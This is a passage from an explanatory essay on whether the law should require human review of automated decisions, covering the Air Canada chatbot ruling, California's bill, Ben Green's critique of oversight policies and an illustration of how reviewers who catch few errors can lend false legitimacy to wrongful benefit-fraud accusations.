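The ruling made Air Canada pay for this error but let the airline decide how to prevent others, without requiring a person to read every answer. That may be enough for small, visible losses, because a company that pays for its errors has a reason to apply the cost rule honestly. Reading millions of conversations would cost far more than an occasional refund.

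### Can required review make things worse?

Liability works less well when victims don't know about a mistake or can't afford to pursue it. Moffatt had the chatbot's answer in writing and went to a tribunal over a few hundred dollars, but a worker whom software has wrongly rated as unproductive may never see the rating. If most such errors cost the employer nothing, it will review fewer cases than would be worthwhile once the workers' losses are counted. This is a strong argument for requiring review by law.

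Another argument for human review doesn't depend on error rates. A worker who missed a week because her child was in hospital may want to explain this to someone who can make an exception, because software that applies its rule correctly would still treat her absence like any other. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026) argued in its analysis of California's bill that automated systems can find patterns at a scale no person could match, but are hazardous for life-changing decisions without proper oversight.

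Green argues that rules on human oversight can do harm. He examined 41 policies on human oversight of algorithms used by governments. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machines, 14 emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement. He found little evidence to support any of these approaches, because most research suggests that people are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong.

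Green gives examples of people trusting software too much and of people overriding it badly. Police in London who reviewed matches from live facial recognition judged them correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges often override the recommendations of software that estimates a defendant's risk, but frequently to detain people it recommended releasing, and they do this more often when the defendant is Black. Green acknowledges a more encouraging case in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

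Green argues that requiring human approval makes a flawed system look acceptable if people can't catch its errors. Suppose a city's software wrongly accuses 1,000 people of benefit fraud, and its staff must confirm each accusation. If they catch errors at the same rate as Anthropic's testers, they clear 136 people and confirm 864 false accusations. The city can tell those 864 people that a person decided their case. It can also blame the staff for the mistakes, although they didn't choose the software and perhaps had only two minutes for each file.

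The objection is strongest against rules that require only a person's presence. It is weaker against a rule like California's, which forbids the employer to use a result that the reviewer can't support, though even that rule doesn't require anyone to measure how often reviewers find errors. Green also wrote in 2021, before the cardiology trial showed that experts with the right information can sometimes do much better.

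Green proposes that an agency first justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all. He doesn't want governments to let algorithms decide alone, but an agency that plans to rely on human oversight would have to show evidence that the oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could use the system only after approval. In the benefit-fraud example, the city would have to test its staff on files with known errors before accusing anyone, and a catch rate of 13.6 percent would count against using the software.
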